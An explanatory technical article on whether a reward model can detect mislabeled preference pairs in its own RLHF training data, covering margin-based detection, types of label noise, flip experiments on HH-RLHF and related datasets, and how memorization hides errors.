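# Can a Reward Model Find the Wrong Labels in Its Own Training Data?

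## What is a wrong preference label, and what would it mean to detect one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which answers are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers got high scores from the reward model.

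Some of the recorded preferences are wrong, and those errors can reach the finished assistant through the reward model. A common way to look for them is to train the reward model on the dataset, then flag the cases where its scores contradict the recorded choice. How well this works depends partly on what counts as an error.

### From a choice to a margin

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used public collection of these pairs. For the helpfulness data, crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and they picked the more helpful one.

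A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of paired comparisons, turns that margin into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 gives the recorded choice a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training minimizes the log loss, −log σ(margin), averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the probability of the recorded choice is high, and it grows steadily as the margin becomes more negative.

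*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints an HH-RLHF conversation about dating in which the user calls board games a great idea and asks for other recommendations. The chosen answer talks about board games again and offers to invent one. The rejected answer suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 0.4 and the rejected one 1.6. The margin is −1.2, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 23%, and the loss is 1.46. With the label reversed, the margin would be +1.2, the probability 77% and the loss 0.26. A negative margin means that the model's ranking contradicts the label, and here most readers would probably also prefer the rejected answer.

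These probabilities can be fairly accurate. Bai and colleagues compared margins with actual choices on held-out pairs and found that models trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. But the formula predicts which answer a crowd worker will pick, and that answer may not be the better one.

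Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it still implies a reward for each answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives this reward as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. Subtracting the rejected answer's implied reward from the chosen answer's gives a margin, which enters the same formula and loss.

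### Four things that go by the name of noise

Label noise means labels that differ from the preference the dataset was meant to record, so the amount of noise is undefined until someone specifies that preference. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) make this point with a model from survey research. They treat a label as a true value plus error, and split the error into item difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. For subjective tasks, they let the true value vary between annotators. Preference data contain both objective and subjective tasks, and the word "noise" covers at least four different things.

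The simplest kind of wrong label is a slip, where the annotator preferred one answer by their own standard but marked the other. The board-game label looks like one. Tiredness or distraction can cause a slip, and the same person might label the pair correctly on another day. Such a label is uncontroversially wrong and can be fixed by reversing it. Three members of Yeh and colleagues' laboratory relabeled 160 HH-RLHF pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and the majority judged the rejected answer better in 25% of them. Some of these must be slips, but others may be differences of judgment between three researchers and one crowd worker. Plain mislabeling accounted for only 2% of the pairs on which the three disagreed among themselves, but that is a poor guide to how common slips are, because relabelers tend to agree on obvious slips.

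Other labels record a forced choice between equal answers. In a further 25% of the 160 pairs, the relabelers judged both answers bad. In one pair, the user asks whether to rob a neighbor's house late at night, and both answers help with the plan. An annotator who has to pick one of them picks more or less at random, so neither label is a mistake and reversing it gains nothing. Anthropic's crowd workers also rated how strong their preference was, and Bai and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by leaving out comparisons with the weakest rating. Many bad-versus-bad pairs evidently got through anyway.

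Some labels that look wrong record honest minority preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. By its criteria, which set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who likes brevity will leave a label that looks reversed to anyone who wants detail. That label is an error only if the dataset is meant to record what most people prefer, rather than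 what this annotator preferred.

Distinguishing a labeling mistake from a difference in taste takes information that preference pairs usually lack, such as the annotator's reason for the choice. *VariErr NLI* (2024) collected such reasons for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators explained their labels, and in a second round the same four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. These judgments allowed the researchers to separate errors from plausible variation.

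The last kind is a bias that many annotators share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That alone doesn't prove the labels wrong, since a list may be clearer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of similar tendencies toward longer answers and toward sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement with the user. The error is clearer in a case from Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Those labels are wrong according to the instruction, but a second crowd worker might well have agreed with them.

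Unlike random slips, shared bias is systematic, so a model trained on the labels can learn it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts the sources of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic part. Some momentary lapses may also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically, and that the distortion persists through reward modeling.

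### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Researchers first doubted preference data because people often disagreed on the labels. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, though they tested only about 320 pairs and suspected that these were a poor subsample. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labelers 77.3%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the 63% and 72.6% figures as reasons to expect incorrect and ambiguous labels in such datasets.

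An agreement rate of 72.6% between two annotators is consistent with very different rates of wrong labels. If every pair has one right answer and each annotator misses it independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 72.6% gives an error rate of about 16%, not 27.4%. Annotators who make no errors would also agree 72.6% of the time if they agreed on every clear pair and chose at random on the 55% of pairs whose answers were equally good. Differences of taste could produce the same rate without any errors. Annotators who share a bias could agree every time and still be wrong on many pairs.

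Measured agreement rates also depend on the material and the question asked. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers reported that they agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the cases, although discussion can produce conformity as well as correct mistakes. On one subset of the data, the researchers agreed with their hired labelers slightly more often than with each other (77% against 73%, with overlapping margins of error), which gives little reason to think that careless labelers were the main problem. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

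Direct estimates of noise vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.44% of labels are noisy in PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, another set of human preferences. Such a high figure for SHP probably mixes reversed labels with close and contested ones, since labels that were hardly more informative than coin tosses would be the result if nearly half of them really favored the worse answer.

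### Ranking labels by suspicion

Detecting wrong labels takes two steps. The first is to give every label a suspicion score and rank the dataset by it. The simplest score is the negative margin, which puts the pairs where the model disagrees most strongly with the label first. Wang and colleagues, for instance, averaged the margins of ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF. The second step is to choose a threshold and flag every label that scores above it. A margin of zero is the natural threshold, but others are possible. Some flagged labels will be correct, since an outcome with a probability of 23% still happens sometimes.

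Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 labels, that 200 of them are wrong, and that a detector flags 250. The counts are invented.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Flagging at random would give a precision of 20%, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset.

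Moving the cut trades precision against recall, and which matters more depends on what happens to the flagged pairs. Reversing all 250 flagged labels would correct 150 wrong labels and make 100 correct ones wrong, leaving 150 wrong labels where there were 200. Suppose 90 of the 100 most suspicious labels are wrong. Flagging only those 100 raises precision to 90% and lowers recall to 45%. Reversing them leaves only 120 wrong labels, even though the detector now misses more than half of the errors. If people are going to check every flagged pair by hand, the looser cut may be better, because a false alarm then takes some of their time but doesn't introduce an error.

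AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the detector ranks the labels, without choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the detector only sorted the labels into the top 100, the next 150 and the remaining 750, its AUROC would be about 0.84.

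A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. If the detector catches the same 75% of wrong labels and falsely flags the same 12.5% of right ones, but only 5% of the labels are wrong, its precision falls from 60% to 24%.

### Two circularity problems

Filling in such a table requires knowing which labels are wrong. There are two reasons to doubt that a reward model trained on the dataset can reliably identify them.

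One problem is that the model has been fitted to the label it is supposed to check. Training pushes up the margin of every pair, and under the log loss the push is strongest where the model's ranking contradicts the label. At a margin of −1.2 it is more than three times as strong as at +1.2. The board-game pair might start with a negative margin and end with a positive one, and a detector that uses only the final margin would classify the label as correct.

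The other is that the model learns what a good answer is from the same annotators who made the errors, even when the pair being checked is left out of training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so most of what they had learned was common to the labelers. They can learn shared mistakes too. If crowd workers regularly favor answers with dead links, a reward model can learn to score such answers higher, and the labels that most need correcting will then have clearly positive margins and rank low on the list of suspected errors.

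## How can a model trained on wrong labels recognize some of them?

A reward model has one set of parameters for the whole dataset, so unless it memorizes individual pairs, its score for an answer depends on what annotators chose in thousands of similar cases. If errors are rare and scattered, most of those cases are labeled correctly. The model can then rank a mislabeled pair correctly even though it was trained on the wrong label. How often this happens depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern.

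### Why random flips leave the ranking intact

Take a large group of similar pairs, say pairs in which one answer addresses the user's question and the other evades it. Annotators prefer the direct answer in a share p of these pairs. Now suppose that random slips reverse a share ε of the labels. A recorded label favors the direct answer either because the annotator chose it and no slip occurred, or because the annotator chose the evasive answer and a slip reversed the label. The observed preference rate q is therefore

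q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect of the flips easier to see:

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Flips move the observed rate toward one half, but it stays on the same side of one half as the true rate as long as ε is below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and above 1/2 the labels favor the wrong answer.

The log loss on this group is lowest when the margin is ln(q / (1 − q)), where the Bradley-Terry formula reproduces the observed rate q. If p is 0.9 and slips reverse 20% of the labels, the observed rate falls from 0.9 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the ideal margin falls by about half, from 2.20 to 1.05, but stays positive. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of flipped labels, and for closer pairs on which only 60% of annotators prefer the better answer.

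| Share of labels flipped | Observed rate, p = 0.9 | Ideal margin, p = 0.9 | Observed rate, p = 0.6 | Ideal margin, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

This is enough to make a working detector. Suppose that the group with p = 0.9 contains 1,000 pairs and that slips reverse 200 labels. Annotators originally chose the direct answer 900 times and the evasive answer 100 times. Slips reverse 180 of the direct choices and 20 of the evasive ones, which leaves 260 labels in favor of the evasive answer. The ideal model gives each of these a margin of −1.05, so it flags them all. Of the 260 flagged labels, 180 come from slips and 80 are honest minority choices, so precision is 69%. Recall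 is 90%, since the model misses only the 20 slips that turned a minority choice into a majority one. If the dataset is meant to record what most people prefer, the minority choices count as errors too, and all 260 flags are correct.

The same method does much worse on the closer pairs. With p = 0.6 and 20% of labels reversed, the model flags 440 of 1,000 labels, but only 120 of those were reversed. Precision is 27%, barely above the 20% random flagging would achieve. But these flags have margins of only −0.24, so they rank below the flags from the clearer group. Sorting labels by margin therefore puts the more reliable flags first, even when a cutoff at zero produces many false alarms.

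### What the argument assumes

The derivation requires the flips to be random with respect to which answer is better. The error rate can still vary, for example by being higher on long conversations than on short ones, and the ranking stays correct in each group where the rate is below one half. But the derivation fails if the errors run mostly in one direction. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of those annotators mark the longer one out of habit, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The recorded labels then favor the shorter answer only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, but the model learns the wrong ranking and flags correct labels as wrong.

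The model also needs enough similar pairs. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so the model has to estimate a pair's preference rate from other pairs that resemble it. When the observed rate is 0.74, a majority of 25 labels will favor the better answer more than 99% of the time. When flips have lowered the rate to 0.58, a majority will favor it only about 79% of the time. An unusual prompt may have no similar pairs in the dataset, which leaves the model with little evidence besides the label itself.

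Finally, the model has to generalize from similar pairs rather than memorize individual labels, because it gives a positive margin to a flipped label it has memorized.

### What planted flips do to reward models

Researchers can check the first part of this argument by flipping labels on purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this in four public preference datasets, using four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. As the share of flipped labels grew, the models' predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5 without crossing it, as the derivation predicts. The probabilities approached 0.5 sooner on HH-RLHF than on most of the other datasets, which they took as a hint that its labels were noisier to begin with.

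"Unaffected" was too strong, however. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, but random guessing is right 50% of the time on this task. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave about 55%, so the model would have lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 78.9% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF.

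Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a more detailed experiment on the same dataset. He reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in 160,800 training pairs and tested the resulting models on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed. He trained DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Each condition had several training runs with different random seeds.

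The accuracy of the DeBERTa models fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, where it was still above 61%. It reached chance only at 50% flips. The margins shrank much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the average margin on the test pairs and estimated that the margin halves at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In the derivation, the margin halves at 25% flips for very close pairs and at lower rates for clearer ones, such as about 19% at p = 0.9. DeBERTa's figure is near that range. Gemma's is above it, so its margins shrank less than an ideal model's would, and real margins evidently depend on more than the observed preference rates. Two models from different families are too few to show whether size caused the difference.

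These planted flips came on top of errors already in the data, which Wu puts at 10–15% of the labels. Some flips corrected labels that were already wrong, so the total error rate is lower than the sum of the two rates. With 10% existing errors and 20% planted flips, the share of wrong labels is 0.10 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.26, or 26%.

Smaller margins can hurt a detector because a model estimates each margin with some error, and that error doesn't shrink along with the signal. As the signal shrinks, more pairs end up on the wrong side of zero. If every estimated margin shrank by the same factor, the order of the pairs would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. At 10% flips, where accuracy had barely moved, the corrupted models already ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, and at 30% flips they ranked 20.4% differently. Some of this is probably ordinary variation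 between training runs, but a detector depends on the rankings of individual pairs, and many of those can change while accuracy stays stable.

The scores also came to depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 at 10% flips and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% flips the labels carry no information about which answer is better, yet the models still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. So the noisier the dataset, the more often a negative margin may show only that the annotator chose the shorter answer, rather than that the label is wrong.

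Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of model, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. He argues that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns. That explanation seems incomplete, since a reversed label on a clear pair should produce a very negative margin and so an even stronger push in training. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that findings about random flips may not apply to errors that cluster on certain kinds of pair, as real slips probably do on close ones.

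In a second set of tests, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used HelpSteer2, whose annotators record which answer is better and by how much on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of these labels with random points on the scale and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the result. They then scored it on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. The average score was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with a quarter replaced, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters and 0.532 with all.

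Replacing half of the labels with random ones reverses only about 21% of the preferences, and replacing three quarters reverses about 32%. This is because a random point on a seven-point scale reverses a real preference three times in seven, matches its direction three times in seven and turns it into a tie once in seven. The loss function also differs from the usual one because it uses the strength ratings. The score for reasoning questions fell from 0.804 to 0.619 as the noise rose to 50%, then climbed back to 0.724 at 75%, which suggests that chance variation between runs is large. Overall, though, scores decline gradually.

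In another series, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down the scale, which changes the strength of a preference but never reverses it. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench average was 0.846. Errors in how strongly annotators preferred an answer barely harmed the ranking, while errors about which answer they preferred did the damage expected from the derivation.

### Ten reward models and a quarter of the training pairs

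Unlike planted flips, annotators' errors may not be random. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, looked for the errors already present in HH-RLHF. They pooled the dataset's roughly 170,000 pairs and reserved a tenth for validation. They trained ten reward models, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on the same training pairs, each in a different random order. For each pair, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten margins and their mean, which they called preference strength.

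Averaging ten models reduces estimation error because the random effects of training order partly cancel out. But the models' errors are not independent, since all ten learned from the same labels. A habit common among the annotators would influence them all in the same direction.

The mean margin was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, which means that the models, on average, scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the labels. In one of these pairs, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer says only that this is a tough one, while the rejected answer recommends breaking the material into parts, reviewing it regularly, avoiding distractions and getting enough rest. The mean margin is −5.86, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The mean margin is close to zero, at 0.0027, for a pair in which the user wants help with an outdoor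 running routine and both answers ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. A third pair, in which the user asks for a singer's home address, has a margin of 9.16. The chosen answer refuses, and the rejected one supplies the address.

The first example looks like the kind of slip that, according to the derivation, a model can catch. HH-RLHF must contain many pairs in which one answer is useful and the other gives almost no information, and annotators must usually have picked the useful one. The size of the margins is harder to interpret. If random slips reversed even 1% of labels for every kind of pair, the ideal margin could not exceed ln(99), or about 4.6, in size. Margins of −5.86 and 9.16 are therefore better used to rank pairs than to estimate probabilities.

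The averaged scores contradict about 25% of the models' own training labels, but like disagreement between annotators, this figure isn't an error rate. If annotators split 75 to 25 on every kind of pair, a perfect model of their preferences would contradict a quarter of the labels, even if every annotator had reported their preferences accurately. Errors could also be more common than 25% if the models had fitted some of them or had learned them as the general rule.

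In a follow-up paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to OpenAI's summarization data and found negative mean margins for about 15% of the training pairs. They interpret the lower figure as a sign of cleaner labels. The labels may be cleaner, but the annotators' choices could also be easier for a reward model to predict because summarizing a single post is a narrower task than open conversation.

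### Which pairs GPT-4 checked

To test whether the margins were related to correctness, the Fudan researchers had GPT-4 judge the pairs. They sorted the pairs by mean margin, divided them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label. Agreement rose with the margin, from 16.4% in the group with the lowest margins to 54.4% in the group with margins nearest zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest.

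The GPT-4 comparison is the study's strongest evidence that margins can rank labels by reliability, but it uses the validation set, whereas the 25% figure comes from the training set. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, which accompanies the released data, lists about 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs. The data include margins for both sets but GPT-4 labels only for the validation pairs.

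It matters a good deal whether the ten models had seen the validation pairs, but the study never states this outright. Wang and colleagues reserved 10% of the data for validation, used the rest for training, and report that the ten models trained on the same preference data. The follow-up describes the same split and says that the pairs behind the 25% figure were used in training, but it doesn't say this about the validation pairs. The ten models therefore probably never trained on the validation pairs. If so, the GPT-4 comparison tested held-out scores, while the 25% figure rests on in-sample scores.

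On that reading, the GPT-4 comparison is evidence that when models strongly contradict a label they have never seen, GPT-4 usually contradicts it too. It doesn't show that the in-sample margins are equally informative, because training has pushed each of those margins toward the label being checked. The 25% figure has no independent check, so we can't tell from these data how many of the roughly 38,000 training pairs with negative margins GPT-4 would have relabeled. If the natural reading is wrong and the models were trained on the validation pairs, the comparison would instead be evidence for in-sample scoring, and there would be no evidence for held-out scoring.

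Even for the validation pairs, the 16.4% figure describes an extreme group of 500 pairs, about 3% of the validation set. Taking GPT-4's judgment as correct, a detector that flagged only those pairs would have a precision of nearly 84%. A detector that flagged every pair with a negative margin would be less precise, because its least suspicious flags would come from around the 54.4% group, where only about 46% of the labels are wrong by GPT-4's judgment. Its overall precision would fall between about 46% and 84%. The invented groups above followed the same pattern, with the most negative margins giving the most reliable flags and the pairs near zero giving little better than guesses.

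It is less clear how reliably GPT-4 identifies the better answer. The researchers report that it agreed with human judges 91% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 93% of the time. But those figures come from comparing the outputs of their finished models, which may have been easier to tell apart than the pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 and the reward models could also both favor long, orderly answers, in which case their agreement would overstate how often both are right.

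### Retraining on the suspicious pairs

The Fudan researchers also tested the margins without GPT-4. They sorted the training pairs by mean margin, cut them into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each part. The models trained on the two lowest parts scored worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the third and fourth scored about 50%. The rest did well, although the model trained on the highest-margin part wasn't the best. Its training loss fell very quickly while its validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on simple patterns.

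If the lowest-ranked labels had been pure noise, a model trained on them would have scored at chance. It scored below chance, which means that these labels consistently oppose preferences that hold on unseen pairs. So the ten models had detected a real pattern in labels they were themselves trained on. This is good evidence that the original signal survived the errors, which is consistent with the derivation.

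It is weaker evidence that the labels are wrong. The researchers chose these pairs because their labels contradict the ten models, so a model trained only on them will learn the opposite of what the ten models learned, even if the dataset has no errors. For example, if most annotators preferred detailed answers and a minority preferred short ones, the lowest parts would contain the minority's choices. A model trained on them would favor short answers and do badly on a validation set dominated by the majority's choices.

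The next experiment has the same limitation. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest parts and trained a new model on them, validation accuracy rose to about the level of models trained on ordinary pairs. They concluded that their margins identify incorrect preferences and that such pairs still contain useful information. But reversing these labels makes them agree with the ten models' rankings. The new model therefore learns those rankings indirectly, and it should score well on the validation set whether the original labels were mistakes or minority opinions.

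The researchers also varied how much of the sorted data a model received. When they started with the lowest-margin pairs and added more, the model needed a large amount of good data to overcome the effect of the bad. When they started with the highest-margin pairs, validation accuracy didn't decline during training as long as they left out the suspicious pairs.

On the full training set, they compared ordinary training with training after reversing the lowest 10% of labels. In the follow-up, the ordinary model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell, while the accuracy of the model trained on the partly reversed labels stayed stable. At 32 pairs per step, 4,500 steps is a little less than one pass through the 151,000 training pairs, so the decline began around when the model started seeing pairs a second time.

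The corrected labels also improved the language models trained with these reward models on harmful prompts, but not on prompts testing helpfulness. The follow-up used GPT-4-turbo to compare answers from a model trained with the partly reversed labels and one trained in the ordinary way, on 100 prompts of each type. The first model won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on harmful prompts, and won 20 and lost 20 on helpfulness prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts may have been noisier, and that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict in training. Later researchers have compared the ten-model method with other ways of cleaning preference data, and some of their results were less favorable.

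One result in the follow-up fits the theory of random slips poorly. The researchers evaluated their models on three versions of the validation set: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. On the original labels, the ordinary model reached a higher peak than the models trained with corrections, but it didn't on the other two versions. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. But random slips in the training pairs contain no information about those in the validation pairs, so learning them can't raise validation accuracy. The ordinary model must have learned something that recurs in both sets and that the corrections partly removed. It could be a legitimate preference that GPT-4's labels don't reflect, or a mistake that many annotators made.

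## Does a reward model hide errors by memorizing its own training pairs?

In the earlier example of 1,000 similar pairs, the ideal model flagged all 260 labels that favored the evasive answer. That model treats all the pairs alike, but a real reward model can respond to the particular words of each pair. It can therefore lower its loss further by raising the margin of one mislabeled pair, perhaps above zero, while barely changing the other 999.

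### How a pair raises its own margin

During training, each pair always pushes its own margin toward the recorded label, because the loss contains no information about whether that label is right. The strength of this push is 1 − σ(margin), which is the probability the model still gives to the answer the annotator did not choose.

At the ideal margin in the example, each of the 740 majority labels pushes with a strength of 0.26, and each of the 260 minority labels pushes the other way with a strength of 0.74. Both totals are about 192, so the ranking that the pairs share stops moving. But each label still pushes on its own pair, and the 260 suspicious labels push hardest. If a pair with a suspicious label contains an odd phrase that the other pairs lack, training can use the phrase to raise that pair's margin with little effect on the other pairs.

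The size of this effect is easiest to calculate for logistic regression, where the margin is a weighted sum of fixed features of the pair. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, derived an approximation that, in the terms used here, reads

m_in ≈ m_out + κ(1 − σ(m_in))

Here m_in is the pair's in-sample margin, m_out is its held-out margin, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the pair can move its own prediction. The formula comes from taking a model trained on all the other pairs and adding this one. The new pair pulls the parameters toward its label, but moving them raises the loss on the other pairs, so the parameters settle where the two effects balance. κ is how far the margin moves per unit of pull. The pull weakens as the margin rises, which is why m_in appears on both sides.

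Suppose the board-game pair, whose label looks like a slip, has a held-out margin of −1.2. With κ = 1, the in-sample margin is about −0.56, because the push at that margin is about 0.64 and −1.2 + 0.64 = −0.56. The margin is still negative, so the detector still flags the error. With κ = 3, the push is about 0.46, and three times that is about 1.37. This raises the in-sample margin to about +0.17, so the detector no longer flags the error. The table gives the in-sample margins for other cases.

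| Held-out margin | In-sample margin, κ = 1 | In-sample margin, κ = 3 | In-sample margin, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −2.11 | −0.88 | +0.58 |
| −1.2 | −0.56 | +0.17 | +1.17 |
| 0.0 | +0.40 | +0.88 | +1.63 |
| +1.2 | +1.40 | +1.67 | +2.20 |

The margin changes sign when the held-out score is −κ/2. If κ = 3, a cutoff at zero misses every error whose held-out score is between −1.5 and 0.

Because a pair's push on its own score is never negative, a pair with a negative in-sample margin has an even more negative held-out margin. The push can therefore remove flags, both true and false, but can't create them. The ten-model Fudan ensemble gave negative margins to 25% of HH-RLHF training pairs. If the approximation holds for large reward models, held-out scoring would have given negative margins to more.

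The pairs keep their order in every column of the table. If κ were the same for all pairs, memorization would leave the AUROC unchanged, and raising the cutoff above zero would recover the lost flags. The ranking gets worse because κ varies between pairs. For example, a mislabeled pair with a held-out margin of −1.2 and a κ of 10 ends up at +1.17, so it looks less suspicious than a correctly labeled pair with a held-out margin of 0 and a κ of 1, which ends up at +0.40.

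*A scalable estimate of the extra-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out* (2018) expresses the same push through leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an observation's own label influences its fitted value. At a margin near zero, a leverage of 0.2 corresponds to κ = 1 and a leverage of 0.43 to κ = 3. A recent version of the formula, in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026), shows that leverage is kept low by other training examples with similar features and by a penalty on large parameters. Unusual pairs have few such neighbors, so their labels influence their own scores the most. The rest of the dataset also offers the least evidence about the right answer for these pairs.

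κ can be near 1 without an enormous model. Sur and Candès's theory gives a value of 0.96 for one setting they simulated, with 4,000 observations and 400 features. With enough features, a weighted sum can fit every label, and the logistic model then has no finite best solution. The margins keep growing as training continues and all eventually become positive, so a cutoff at zero flags nothing.

Unlike logistic regression, reward model training changes the features as well as the weights, and it usually stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

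### Comparing the same pair in and out of training

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the effect directly. They trained 25 reward models, each on a different subset of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 of the subsets. They defined a pair's memorization as the average probability of the recorded choice under the 20 models trained on that pair, minus the average under the five that were not. If training on the board-game pair raised its margin from −1.2 to +0.17, the probability would rise from 23% to 54%, and its memorization would be 0.31.

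The researchers used two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked with language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100, which yields about 58,000 preference pairs. The responses to each opening message came from a pool of 21 models. The other dataset, which they call COMMUNITY, is the English part of a collection in which people picked the best of four responses written by a single model. It has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs. The reward model was a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which tends to cause less memorization than training the whole network.

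The researchers split the data by user, so the five held-out models had seen none of the choices made by the user who judged a given pair. This keeps the user's tastes from leaking into the held-out score, but the difference between the two groups of models then includes whatever the other 20 learned about the user, as well as the effect of the pair itself. The researchers think this matters little, since memorization varied much more within users than between them. The held-out score is also a noisy estimate for any single pair because it averages only five models.

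Most pairs had a higher probability in-sample than held out, as the formula predicts. Many had a high probability in both cases, and pairs with a large gap were rare. This is only mildly reassuring, because wrong labels may also be a small share of the dataset, and the pairs with a large gap could include many of them.

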